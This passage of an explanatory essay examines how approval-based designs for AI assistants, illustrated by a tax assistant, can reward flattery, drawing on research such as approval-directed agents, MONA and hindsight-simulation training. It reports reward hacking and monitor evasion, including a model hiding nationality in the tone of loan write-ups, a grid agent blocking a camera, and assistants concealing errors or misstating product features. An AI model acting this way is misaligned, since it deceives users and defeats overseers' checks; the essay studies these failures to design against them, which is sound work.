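| Judges plans by its current rewards, and plans for the effect of later changes to them | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Judges plans by its current rewards, and ignores the effect of later changes | Doesn't avoid the user or alter its rewards, and collects diamonds |

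The agent that avoids the user shows that judging plans by current standards can also go wrong. It never rewrites its own rewards, but it prevents the user from correcting a mistaken goal, which Everitt and colleagues also count as tampering. A personal assistant could do something similar if it had a record that the designer hates hearing about extra errors. If it planned around that recorded preference and tried to preserve it, it would avoid asking her whether she still felt that way.

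These results also depend on assumptions that don't hold when the judge is human. One is that the reward function doesn't affect the world directly. The designer's opinion of her assistant does, because it influences whether she checks its dates, follows its advice or cancels her subscription.

Everitt and colleagues discuss another approach that may suit a human judge better. The agent works out what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and optimizes that function. The tax assistant would estimate whether the designer would have accepted the repair after a plain correction with a link to the source, so a lavish apology could no longer improve the result. But the assistant would have to predict her reaction to a message it never sent. Everitt and colleagues also warn that such agents may seek more information about what the user wants, possibly in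 undesirable ways, such as by interrogating her.

### Which reply would each rule choose?

Suppose the assistant has corrected the designer's filing deadline and then discovers that another date it gave her is wrong. It could send an honest reply that admits the second error, or a soothing one that hides it. The probability that she will approve is 0.45 for the honest reply and 0.75 for the soothing one. The table compares these figures with the ratings that two versions of her would give if they judged the replies in advance. All the numbers are invented.

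| Rule | Honest reply | Soothing reply | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the chance that she approves later | 0.45 | 0.75 | Soothing |
| Choose what she would rate higher if she knew everything relevant | 0.90 | 0.05 | Honest |
| Choose what she would rate higher without knowing about the second error | 0.60 | 0.80 | Soothing |

An assistant whose goal was to open the gate would follow the first rule and hide the error. The second rule is approval-direction as Christiano intends it. A fully informed user knows that the soothing reply leaves out the error, and so rates that reply 0.05.

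The third rule is also approval-direction, and it still picks the wrong reply. The assistant considers what the designer would think of each reply now, and the soothing one looks better to her because she doesn't know about the second error. Judging replies in advance removes the reward for influencing her later reaction, but it doesn't help when she already lacks a relevant fact.

Researchers call the missing condition informed oversight, which means that the overseer knows what the agent knows about the action. Christiano gives the example of an AI choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer needs to know which box is more likely to hold the diamond given the AI's evidence, but not where it actually is. Similarly, the designer wouldn't need to be a tax expert, but she would need to know that her assistant had found a second wrong date.

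The overseer may not need to be informed every time. Let *q* be the probability that the rating comes from the informed version of the designer, with the uninformed version supplying the rest. The expected ratings are then

honest reply: 0.90*q* + 0.60(1 − *q*) = 0.60 + 0.30*q*

soothing reply: 0.05*q* + 0.80(1 − *q*) = 0.80 − 0.75*q*

The honest reply scores higher when *q* exceeds 0.20 ÷ 1.05, or about 19%. Informed checks on one reply in five would therefore be just enough, provided the assistant couldn't predict which replies would be checked. If it could, it would be honest in those replies and soothing in the rest. The model trained by Williams and colleagues similarly learned which users would reward bad advice.

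A small reward for later approval could make the agent choose the soothing reply again. With informed checks on a quarter of replies, the honest reply scores 0.675 and the soothing reply 0.6125. The soothing reply's probability of opening the gate is 0.30 higher, so a bonus of about 0.21 for opening it would erase the honest reply's lead.

### Does approval-direction turn back into approval-seeking?

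An agent that chooses the action with the highest expected rating is still maximising something. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, IssaRice records the worry that it would therefore try to trick its overseer into giving high ratings, as an agent with a goal might. A related worry is that the best way to predict a person could involve creating something inside the agent that has its own goals and eventually takes over.

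*In defense of maximization*, Christiano's article on Arbital, addresses the first worry. He describes a system that mostly acts alone, while its overseer reviews a small sample of its actions before it takes them. The system always chooses the action it expects the overseer would rate highest if they reviewed it. Christiano concedes that the highest-rated action might be one the overseer is bound to misunderstand, or one backed by an argument that exploits human weaknesses. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal could compromise the overseer's computer.

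He still thinks the problem is manageable, partly because the overseer rates actions rather than their consequences, so a rating can go wrong in fewer ways. IssaRice summarises a similar reply, that a long scheme to trick the overseer will fail unless the overseer would rate every action in it highly. How much this helps depends on what counts as one action. For a chat assistant the natural unit is a message, and the soothing reply can mislead the designer in a single message.

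Christiano also suggests that other AI systems help the overseer. Slightly weaker ones could look for flaws in the rating process beforehand, and equally capable ones could point out misunderstandings or argue for a different action. This is more promising in the tax case, since a second assistant with access to the same records could mention the other wrong date. It would be less useful if both assistants had learned to prefer soothing replies.

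Christiano's most ambitious suggestion is to make the agent's internal steps approval-directed too. An assistant would then not search for wording that the designer was likely to misread, because she wouldn't approve of that search. He considers it an open question whether anyone can organise an intelligent system this way. In his original essay, he doubted that approval-directed agents could come from training that rewards good behaviour without controlling how a system works inside, but he later thought they probably could. This matters because developers train today's assistants in roughly that way, and good ratings in training don't guarantee that a model is guided by the considered judgement the ratings were meant to represent.

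### Would the predicted user stay accurate?

An approval-directed agent needs a model of its overseer, because nobody can review every plan it considers. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that such a model would generalise safely. In Christiano's account of the objection on Arbital, the model might learn that people approve of whatever maximises some measure of value, get that measure slightly wrong, and predict that people would approve of something that kills them.

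Christiano replies that this would be a "comically bad prediction", and that it should be easy to learn that people don't usually endorse actions that leave them dead. Ryan Carey, commenting on the essay, thinks this may hold for actions similar to those people normally take. But an agent that searches for the highest-rated action may find a very unusual one, where its model of the overseer is least reliable.

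Yudkowsky gives an example of how a sensible prediction could still be badly wrong. A person can see inside ten barrels, but the AI cannot. The first nine contain red balls, and each time the person says "red". The tenth contains white balls, and the AI predicts "red" again. The person finds this a ridiculous mistake, but it was a reasonable guess given the AI's evidence.

A tax assistant could make the same kind of mistake. After the designer accepts nine short, cheerful answers about deadlines, it might predict that she would like a similar answer about deductions. But she accepted those nine because she could check them herself. She can't check the answer about deductions, so on reflection she would want the rule and its source.

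Christiano sees this as a learning problem whose difficulty researchers can measure. Yudkowsky worries, in a comment on another Arbital essay, that the measurements may not cover the cases that matter. A simple system could do perfectly in tests that resemble its training and then fail in an untested situation. They were arguing about AI far more capable than people, where one failure could be fatal. A company with a tax assistant can tolerate finding some failures by trial and error, as long as it eventually hears about them, but it may never hear about wrong deductions.

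### What if the overseer knows too little?

Arthur acts only when a decision looks good to both him and Hugh, so Christiano accepts that the less capable of the two limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. On Arbital, he writes that act-based agents share the drawback of having "only as much foresight as the user". He thinks users need to be roughly the intellectual peers of their AI systems but can be slower, taking a few days, for example, to evaluate a decision that the AI made in seconds.

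The designer knows less about tax law than her assistant, and she won't spend days on an expense claim. Christiano would let her delegate the judgement to people she trusts, or use other AI systems to help her. An accountant could rate the assistant's replies, or the assistant could predict what the designer would say after an hour with an accountant.

This improves the judgement but weakens the claim that the gate makes the assistant accountable to her. The imagined, well-advised designer can't ask questions or complain. If the real designer says she isn't satisfied and the assistant predicts that she would be after an hour's reflection, someone has to decide whether her statement or the prediction counts. An assistant that always followed its prediction could overrule her whenever the two differed. The strongest reason for giving her control was that she bears the consequences of the mistake,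 and that reason applies to the real designer.

One possible compromise is to let the predicted approval of an informed user guide what the assistant says, while the real user keeps the power to close the matter or leave it open.

### Can imagined approval keep an assistant honest?

Byrnes doubts the training methods that Christiano later developed, but thinks the idea of approval-directed agents is worth rescuing. His evidence that it can work comes from people, particularly those who take pride in being honest.

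He imagines a man called Alex who greatly admires Hugh, who cares about honesty. Alex would love to have Hugh's approval, and might be able to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But when Alex considers the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan immediately feels bad, so Alex is likely to drop it, even if he is confident he would get away with it.

Byrnes attributes this to "Approval Reward", an innate drive that he believes is part of the brain's reward system. On his account, Alex gets a small burst of pleasure when he thinks of himself as someone the people he admires would approve of. The reward comes while he is deciding what to do, so he doesn't have to wait for Hugh to find out. Byrnes thinks this can lead people to act on their self-image even when they expect nobody to know, or expect those they care about most to despise them for it. He admits that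 Alex might deceive Hugh anyway.

An assistant that worked like Alex would admit the second wrong date because it could imagine what an honest adviser, or the designer herself, would think of hiding it. Her actual reaction would matter less. Even if she were furious and left the gate shut for a week, the assistant would have no reason to wish it had kept quiet.

It's hard to generalize from Alex to a language model, however. Byrnes is writing about AI that learns like the human brain, and Approval Reward is his hypothesis about how the brain works. The example shows at most that a mind can restrain itself in this way, which is useful to know but doesn't show how to train a model to do it.

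Imagined approval can also drift. Alex responds to what he believes Hugh values, and he could be mistaken. A reader asked Byrnes what would correct the imagined judge if it came to approve of the wrong things, since an imaginary person provides no feedback. Byrnes replied that he was only trying to understand something people sometimes do, not offering a plan for building safe AI.

This gap is serious for an assistant. If a thousand users thanked it for soothing replies, the user it imagines might start to prefer such replies. Real people are the obvious source of correction, but their reactions can be uninformed or affected by the assistant's own behaviour. Asking them occasionally, after showing them everything the assistant knew, should give better corrections than their everyday thanks.

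### What happens when developers try it?

The closest thing to an experimental test comes from Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), a training method that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) designed to stop agents from learning multi-step reward hacks. In such a hack, an agent earns a high reward through several steps that together amount to something its developers wouldn't want, and at least two of those steps are necessary.

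Suppose the assistant asks the designer which dates to recheck and steers her towards the ones it knows are right. It then rechecks those and reports that everything is fine. If training rewards the whole conversation for ending in approval, it also reinforces the steering question.

Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise

reward for this step + expected rewards for later steps

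whereas MONA chooses it to maximise

reward for this step + the overseer's approval of this step

The overseer considers whether the step is likely to be useful later, but the agent gets no credit for what actually happens. It would therefore learn to ask the steering question only if the overseer thought it was a good question in itself. RLVER, the method described earlier that rewards a simulated user's mood at the end of a conversation, gives an agent much more opportunity to learn this strategy.

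Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three artificial settings. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that were easy to pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, it earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

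In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to approve the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers designed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

The model trained in the ordinary way learned to convey nationality covertly through its tone. It described one teacher's finances favourably when she was Welsh and doubtfully when she was English, though her income and expenses were the same. The monitor detected almost none of this. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the model's accuracy fell sharply, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. The model trained with MONA did about as well as possible without using nationality, and the swap didn't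 affect it.

The monitor may not have caused the concealment, because the model still hid nationality in one run where the researchers accidentally rewarded it for mentioning it. They think the model was already reluctant to do so before this training began. Still, a message whose tone conveys information missing from its words is an uncomfortable precedent for an assistant that learns to manage people's feelings.

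The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it saw a box go in. An agent that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera and then pushed both boxes into the hole, which doubled the main reward. With MONA, the agent pushed in a single box as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent had to plan further ahead to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, though, the researchers could find a planning length that let the agent do the job without cheating.

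The most important result for approval gates came from a variation on the loan experiment. The researchers passed each rewritten application to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and calculated the approval from that copy's decision, instead of having an overseer judge the application. The cheating returned, with the model learning to write in a tone that nudged the fixed copy towards the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a step seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out.

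They rank six ways of producing approval from safest to least safe. The middle column below applies each one to a repair.

| Basis for approval | In the tax case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the step would help the overseer finish the task alone | Could the designer complete the repair herself from here? | Very restrictive |
| The overseer's prediction of how useful the step will be | Does this look like a good way to repair the mistake? | Limited by what she understands |
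| A more capable predictor's judgement | An accountant, or a market in predictions, rates the reply | It may reward something that works for a bad reason |
| A simulation in which the overseer finishes the task | What would she do after reading this? | The assistant can nudge her |
| A simulation in which the AI finishes the task | Would the assistant go on to win her acceptance? | Close to ordinary training |
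| What actually happens | Did she press "settled"? | The same as ordinary training |

A design that rewards the AI when the gate opens belongs in the bottom row. Farquhar and colleagues expect that they would usually choose the prediction in the second row, where the overseer judges a step without seeing what the agent does next.

In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) later tested what happens when software has to learn the overseer's approval. In the data that Farquhar and colleagues released for the camera game, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. With MONA and perfect approval, it never cheated and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the perfect approval with simple models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the agent never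 cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time.

That agent may not have been competent enough to cheat, since it had only 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most of the results also come from single runs. Heath acknowledges both problems and suggests that longer training could improve the agent's behaviour or bring the cheating back. So the pilot doesn't establish that learned approval is safe, and a company would have to rely on learned approval because it can't ask an expert to judge every reply.

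Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think people can still detect and fix those systems' failures. An agent trained with MONA will probably miss some good strategies, because it takes only steps its overseer understands. It also still has a reason to mislead the overseer about its current step. The researchers say MONA cannot prevent sycophancy when a single flattering reply earns a high rating. It might stop an assistant from spending ten messages preparing the designer to accept a bad repair, but the assistant could still hide the second wrong date with a single soothing reply.

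## How could users hold an assistant to account without rewarding flattery?

An approval gate uses one signal to decide how warmly the assistant talks, how carefully it checks its work, and whether the user's complaint is closed. The user can judge the tone and whether she still has a complaint, but she often can't tell whether the assistant's work is right. If a developer separates these decisions, the user can still decide the tone and when her complaint is closed, and the assistant gains little by talking her into a better mood.

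### Five alternatives to the gate

The easiest change is to let the user choose the tone in a settings menu. If she picks "brief and formal", the assistant stays brief and formal until she changes the setting, so it can't earn a warmer relationship by apologizing. This is somewhat less convenient for her because the setting doesn't adjust to her mood. Someone who asked for jokes in January may not want one on the day a penalty notice arrives. The company would also have to test accuracy at each setting, since Ibrahim and colleagues found that warmth can increase errors.

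Repair could end when something outside the conversation confirms the correction. In the tax case, software could compare the new date with the tax authority's website, and a charming apology wouldn't affect the result. The check may still confirm a second wrong date if it reads last year's page, or if the model that made the mistake also does the checking. And no website can confirm that an assistant has made up for a hurtful joke, so in that case the user's own word is the best evidence available.

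A record that the user can inspect and contest would give her the explanation that a simple gate leaves out. It might list the wrong date, the right one, the source of each and the cause of the error. She could mark the entry as disputed and say why. The dispute shouldn't affect the assistant's tone or its willingness to help, because otherwise the assistant would gain by persuading her to drop it. Ordinary software should also log every date the assistant gives, because if the assistant wrote the record itself, it could leave out mistakes she hadn't noticed.

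She can't dispute mistakes she doesn't notice, so somebody else has to look for them. An accountant, or a second AI with access to the same sources, could review a sample of conversations, including ones that nobody complained about. But reviewers may favour replies that look thorough, and they will see her finances. They also don't answer to her unless she can ask for a review and read the result.

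Finally, the developer can set a floor, meaning rules that hold in every relational state. For example, the assistant would always disclose an error it had found and would never agree that a flight was deductible when it wasn't. The relational state could change how the assistant phrased a correction, but the assistant would still have to make it. Creed Space's Bilateral Alignment has a floor like this for safety, and a tax assistant needs one for honesty too.

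| Design | What the user controls | What happens to the incentive to please her | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone settings | How the assistant talks | A pleasing reply no longer unlocks warmth | Some settings may reduce accuracy |
| Release on a verified correction | Little, unless she can ask for another check | Her mood can't end the repair | Many mistakes have no source to check against |
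| Contestable record | Whether a complaint stays open | Small, if an open complaint costs the assistant nothing | She can contest only what she notices |
| Outside review | Whether to request a review | Shifts towards pleasing the reviewer | Cost, privacy and the reviewer's own biases |
| Fixed floor | Nothing below the floor | Flattery can't excuse a false or missing fact | The model may not follow the rule |

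Each of these designs makes up for weaknesses in the others, so a company would do best to combine them. The record gives the user most of her ability to hold the assistant to account, while outside review and the floor do the most to protect her from errors she can't see.

### Can an assistant respond to distress without trying to please?

Most of these designs pay little attention to how the user feels, which would be a poor choice for an assistant that talks to people in distress. But an assistant can consider a user's feelings without trying to earn her approval. *Care-Conditioned Neuromodulation for Autonomy-Preserving Supportive Dialogue Agents* (Manir and Oates, 2026) describes a system that reads the user's state but chooses its reply on other grounds.

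The system starts with a written profile of the user's goals, boundaries, preferences, vulnerability, commitments and sources of stress. In one example, a student with exams coming up has set the boundary "No all-nighters", and then writes that she is thinking of staying up all night to catch up. A small network turns the profile into a "care signal", *m*, between 0 and 1, which is higher for more vulnerable users. The language model then writes five possible replies. For one of them, the care signal controls the temperature, a number that sets how random the model's choice of words is:

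temperature = 0.90 − 0.40*m*

A more vulnerable user therefore gets more predictable wording. Four other models rate each reply from 1 to 5 for how well it supports autonomy (A), its risk of creating dependence (D), its risk of coercion (C) and how supportive it is (S). The system sends the reply with the highest total:

U = 1.00A − 1.00D − 1.25C + 0.35S

This formula does not include the user's reaction. It gives supportiveness a small weight, so a reply that scores one point higher on supportiveness but also one point higher on dependence risk scores 0.65 lower overall. *RLVER*, by contrast, rewards a model for improving the simulated user's mood.

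Manir and Oates used templates to write a benchmark of 2,000 artificial dialogues. The dialogues cover problems such as repeated requests for reassurance, overprotection, and pressure through guilt or fear. They used a very small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and tested each system on 200 dialogues.

| System | Average total |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model alone | 0.16 |
| The care-conditioned reply alone | −0.15 |
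| Best of several replies, without the care signal | 0.03 |
| Model trained to prefer high-scoring replies | 0.34 |
| Full system | 0.41 |

About four-fifths of the full system's lead over the fine-tuned model came from less coercive replies. The average coercion rating fell from 2.05 to 1.89, while the average dependence rating barely changed, from 2.33 to 2.30.

It is hard to tell how much the care signal contributed. The full system chose the care-conditioned reply in only 34 of the 200 dialogues, yet removing the signal lowered the average score by 0.39. If nothing else changed, those 34 replies must have beaten the next best by an average of about 2.3 points, which seems implausible when all five systems' averages lie within 0.6 of one another. The test of the signal is also weak. Its estimates correlated fairly well with users' labelled vulnerability (0.67), but in the published example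 the profile already includes that vulnerability as a number. Inferring it from an angry message about tax would be much harder.

The same four models chose the replies and graded them, so a high total partly shows that the system can satisfy its own graders. Only one person compared the replies, and they preferred the full system's in 14 of 24 pairs. Random choices would favor it at least that often 27% of the time. None of the four ratings measures truth, so a gentle reply that respected the designer's autonomy but gave her the wrong deadline could score very well. The formula is a useful example of how to take distress into account without rewarding approval, but a tax assistant would need to check its facts separately.

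### Asking after the consequences are known

A company can also keep the user as the judge but ask her later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that immediate feedback is unreliable because it depends on what people expect to happen next, and the assistant can influence those expectations. When the designer rates a reply straight away, she is in effect reporting

the average benefit across the outcomes she now expects

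whereas feedback given afterwards reflects

the average benefit across the outcomes that actually follow

An exaggerated promise raises a user's expectations, so it improves the immediate rating. It doesn't change the facts, and if it leads her into a bad decision, it lowers the later rating.

Waiting for real consequences would make training slow and could hurt people. Reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) therefore has a model simulate the consequences and shows them to an evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation may still contain mistakes, but it doesn't use the assistant's claims as evidence of what is true, so the assistant can't get a better rating by causing them.

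Liang and colleagues tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper needs a particular feature, but only the chatbot can see which of three products, if any, have it. Training on immediate feedback from simulated shoppers raised their satisfaction but made their purchases worse. In one case, none of the three televisions had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback said that two did, while the one trained with simulated hindsight said that none did.

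The researchers then ran a study with 200 people, half of whom used each kind of chatbot. They scored a purchase as −1 if the product lacked the required feature. If it had the feature, the purchase scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. Buying nothing scored 0.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
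| Satisfaction straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average purchase score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at the end of the conversation, although one chatbot had served them far worse. If they had pressed a "settled" button at that moment, the company probably could not have learned from the presses which chatbot was honest.

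The improvement extended only slightly to general sycophancy. On a separate test of it, where lower scores are better, the original model scored 0.685, the one trained on immediate feedback 0.700, and the one trained with hindsight 0.667. The human study was also artificial, since participants shopped for features the researchers had assigned and read prewritten replies.

Tax advice is harder to evaluate than advice about televisions because the consequences of a mistake may never appear. If the assistant wrongly approves a deduction and the tax authority doesn't notice, the designer will be happier than if the assistant had correctly told her no. Feedback based on real consequences could then reward the wrong advice. A simulation can avoid this by telling the evaluator what the rule is, as well as whether anyone caught the mistake. Liang and colleagues call the version with complete information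 "oracle hindsight". It requires somebody to know the right answer, so it would supplement the accountant but not replace her.

### Who has the last word on what the user feels?

Even if approval never enters training, an assistant may still misread a user's feelings and act on the mistake. *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* begins with a job candidate rejected by software that scored her "enthusiasm" as low in a video interview. She said she had been nervous and that restraint is a sign of respect in her culture, but she had no way to contest the score. In response, the paper proposes Affective Sovereignty, people's right to remain the final interpreters of their own emotions.

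The proposal turns this right into a penalty score that the software is designed to minimise. The score has three parts: ordinary prediction errors, a penalty for contradicting what users say they feel, and a penalty for manipulating their feelings. The system prompts the user when it is uncertain or when an action would go against their stated preferences. The user can confirm the system's reading, correct it or decline to answer.

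In simulations, this reduced the rate at which the system contradicted users from 32.4% to 14.1%, and the rate at which it repeated a mistake after a correction from 36.4% to 13.2%. The system also left about 70% of decisions to the user, which gave it fewer chances to contradict anyone. The proposal defends leaving these decisions to the user as a form of respect, but a tax client who had to explain her feelings that often would soon switch the feature off. A July 2026 update describes related research on emotional language, but no trial of the system with users. The published abstract lists the proposal's 48-person study as not yet conducted.

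If the designer could overrule how her reply was read, "Fine. Thanks." would no longer open a gate against her will. But that would protect her only from being misread. The assistant might still gain by getting her to say that she was satisfied.

Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, point out that developers usually treat a person's preferences as fixed and independent of the AI. But a long relationship changes both what the person wants and how she judges the AI's behaviour, so a system could do well by changing the user instead of helping her. They call one form of this "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to gain short-term rewards, such as good ratings or longer conversations, in ways that harm the person's long-term well-being.

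Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues describe three dilemmas for such relationships. An assistant may have to choose between what a user wants now and what will benefit her later. It can help her make choices, but its influence may make those choices less her own. And its company may ease her loneliness while making other people seem like too much trouble. The first dilemma matters most for the designer. An assistant that always does her accounts pleases her today, but one that explains each rule may leave her better able to spot its mistakes.

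They argue their case but don't test it experimentally, and they admit that a legitimate change of preference is hard to distinguish from undue influence. They want systems that flag troubling patterns and help people recognise dynamics they wouldn't endorse on reflection.

Letting someone else question a user's satisfaction need not conflict with Affective Sovereignty, because the designer can be mistaken about how well the assistant has served her even when she is right that she feels satisfied. If the company noticed that she closed complaints faster after warm replies, whether or not the corrections were right, it could tell her so and stop treating her closed complaints as evidence of good work. It wouldn't have to tell her that she felt something else, or reopen a complaint she wanted closed.

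### What do developers want?

OpenAI recently made a similar distinction between tone and substance. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it announced on 29 October 2026 that its Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, is now organised around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Honesty includes being truthful about what the model has done and how sure it is. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

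Under the new Spec, the model should adapt its style to what people prefer but approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue from a particular perspective, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks she wants to hear it. The designer could therefore ask for the best case for deducting her flight and get it, but a hopeful tone alone shouldn't get her the same answer.

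Anthropic has approached the matter through the model's character. Fortune (2026) reports that the constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 expresses concern for the model's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being". Anthropic says it cares about these qualities for Claude's own sake and because they may affect its judgement and safety. An approval gate fits badly with that aim, because it makes the assistant's condition depend on whoever is talking to it. The concern about judgement applies even if Claude has no feelings. Soligo and colleagues' experiments showed that repeated rejection can push some models into despairing replies, which don't help users with their problems.

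Someone could object that an assistant whose stance users can't change may ignore them. If the assistant decides when it has repaired its mistake, the designer is again arguing with a system that won't reconsider. OpenAI acknowledges this danger in its new Model Spec. In passages quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026), it warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", but also against one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should raise facts or consequences the user may have overlooked and help her think them over, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of her eventual decision as a decision she has already made.

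On this view, the user can change what the assistant does by telling it what she wants, but her displeasure doesn't change what is true. The assistant should stop mentioning deductions if the designer tells it to, but her flight doesn't become deductible because she is furious that it isn't. This answers the objection well when the dispute is about facts. It's less convincing when she complains that the assistant was patronising, because her reaction is part of the evidence about whether it was.

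Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it, however. *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Model Spec already prohibited sycophancy when the April 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter people. In OpenAI's own tests, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance, and the company says its models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

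The rule must also rank high enough that users cannot override it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) stated that personalisation should never override anything above the level of a "guideline", the weakest kind of rule. But Mowshowitz notes that a user can still explicitly override the next level up, user-level principles. If disclosing errors were only a user-level principle, the designer could switch it off in a bad mood and forget that she had. A developer who wants error disclosure to be part of the floor should ensure that neither the designer's moods nor her settings can change it, and enforce it with ordinary code where possible.

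### What does the law say about reading emotions?

The European Union's AI Act strictly limits the use of AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, as *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?* notes. According to *Interpretive Authority*, these restrictions mainly concern biometric signals, such as facial expressions, voices and physiological data. The Act deals much less directly with emotions inferred from text.

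The limits could apply to a workplace assistant that checks employees' voices for irritation, but might not apply to one that checks their typed messages, even though the evidence discussed earlier gives no reason to think that text is a reliable guide to what people feel. A "settled" button avoids most of this problem because it doesn't infer an emotion.

Other laws address how chatbots respond to distress. California's SB 243, passed in 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referring them to a crisis service. So developers can't always legally ignore how users feel. But under a duty like this, as with ChatGPT's safety routing, the response doesn't depend on the user's approval.

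Responding well is harder once a conversation has gone badly. Anthropic tested this by having models take over difficult conversations partway through, after older Claude models had sometimes handled them poorly. The models read the earlier replies as their own, which made it harder to change direction. Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 73% and the older Opus 4.1 36%. A company whose assistant has to respond to distress should test it in the middle of bad conversations as well as at the start of new ones.

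### The tax case without an approval gate

Suppose the designer uses an assistant built from these parts and has set its tone to "friendly but brief". It wrongly tells her that her return is due on 30 April. She comes back, annoyed, and gives it the right date.

The assistant apologises once. It looks up the deadline, confirms that it is 15 April and links to the page. It also explains that it had used last year's date, which she can check in the log of the pages it read. It then compares every other date it has given her with the official source and finds that one, for a quarterly payment, is also wrong. Under the floor, the assistant must tell her about this second error, even though hearing about it doesn't make her any happier. It keeps the message friendly and brief because that is her setting.

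Repair ends when the software has confirmed both dates. She may still be angry, but the assistant starts offering suggestions again and warns her about her next payment. An approval gate would have withheld that warning. If she doesn't want suggestions, she can turn them off.

She leaves the entry in the record open and writes, "Why didn't you check the year?" The question goes to a person at the company, who has to reply and can see whether other users received last year's dates. The assistant has no reason to charm her into closing the entry, because her decision affects neither its state nor its training. An accountant reviews some of the deductions, and the company waits to ask for her rating until the tax authority has processed her return.

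The user can no longer keep the assistant contrite, but she now has an explanation she can check, a complaint that only she can close, and somebody other than the assistant to answer it. Lange would point out that the company still controls the whole arrangement and could remove the record in its next update unless a contract or regulation prevented it.

This design suits a tax assistant much better than a companion. If a companion app's character has hurt a user's feelings, no official source can confirm the repair, and a log of the insult may make things worse. The design would have to rely more on the user's explicit statement that the matter is closed, so keeping that statement out of training would matter even more.

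### An experiment to separate accountability from approval-seeking

Nobody has compared these designs directly, so it is unclear whether a gate makes an assistant more accountable or more eager to please. Researchers could test this by building four versions of one assistant, all with the same "settled" button. Two would have an approval gate, and the other two would exit repair after a verified correction. Within each pair, one version would use button presses as a training reward, and the other would exclude them from training.

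The participants should be real people, because simulated users may not get tired, polite or resigned in the same way. Each would receive the accounts of a fictional business and complete its tax return with the assistant's help, earning a bonus for accuracy. The assistant would make two planted mistakes, one that participants could spot from their paperwork and another that would be found only when the assistant rechecked its sources. After a first round of conversations, the researchers would train the two versions that use the button and test all four on new people. They should train several copies of each, since a single training run could turn out well or badly by chance.

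The researchers would measure three outcomes:

- *Disclosure:* how often the assistant reports the mistake that the participant hasn't noticed.
- *Agreement with false claims:* how often it accepts a wrong statement about the tax rules. Participants should make an equal number of correct statements, or an assistant that contradicted everyone would look honest.
- *Flattery:* how often it praises poor work or gives in without a reason. Willison quotes a classifier that Anthropic used for this, which checks whether Claude pushes back, maintains its position when challenged, gives praise in proportion to merit and speaks frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. Human raters should check a sample, because models can be poor judges of one another.

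The comparison that matters most is whether the gate changes the effect of training. Here are some invented results for disclosure:

| | Presses discarded | Presses used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Repair ends after a verified correction | 50% | 40% |
| Repair ends when the user presses "settled" | 55% | 20% |

With these figures, the gate alone improves disclosure by 5 points. Training on the button lowers it by 10 points without a gate and by 35 points with one, so the drop is 25 points larger with the gate. The researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that large with about 115 conversations per version, if each came from a different person. Detecting a 10-point effect would take about 700 per version. The versions should also train on equal numbers of presses, because people may press the button more often when they need it to get the assistant's suggestions back.

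If the results looked like this, a company could reasonably keep the gate and discard the signal. If training did the same damage with or without the gate, the reward would be the problem and the gate would be mostly harmless. If disclosure fell in the gated version even when the researchers discarded every press, the model must either be adapting to users within the conversation or already have had the habit of disclosing less.

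These measures could show that an assistant flatters people, but not whether it answers to them. To test this, the researchers could ask some participants to refuse to press "settled". The correction would still contain a mistake in half of these conversations and be right in the other half. An accountable assistant should check again each time, but change its answer only when it finds something wrong. If it fixes 70% of the remaining mistakes and abandons 10% of the correct answers, the 60-point gap means that it is responding to the substance of the complaint. If an assistant instead changes 80% of its wrong answers and 75% of its correct ones, it is mostly responding to the refusal.

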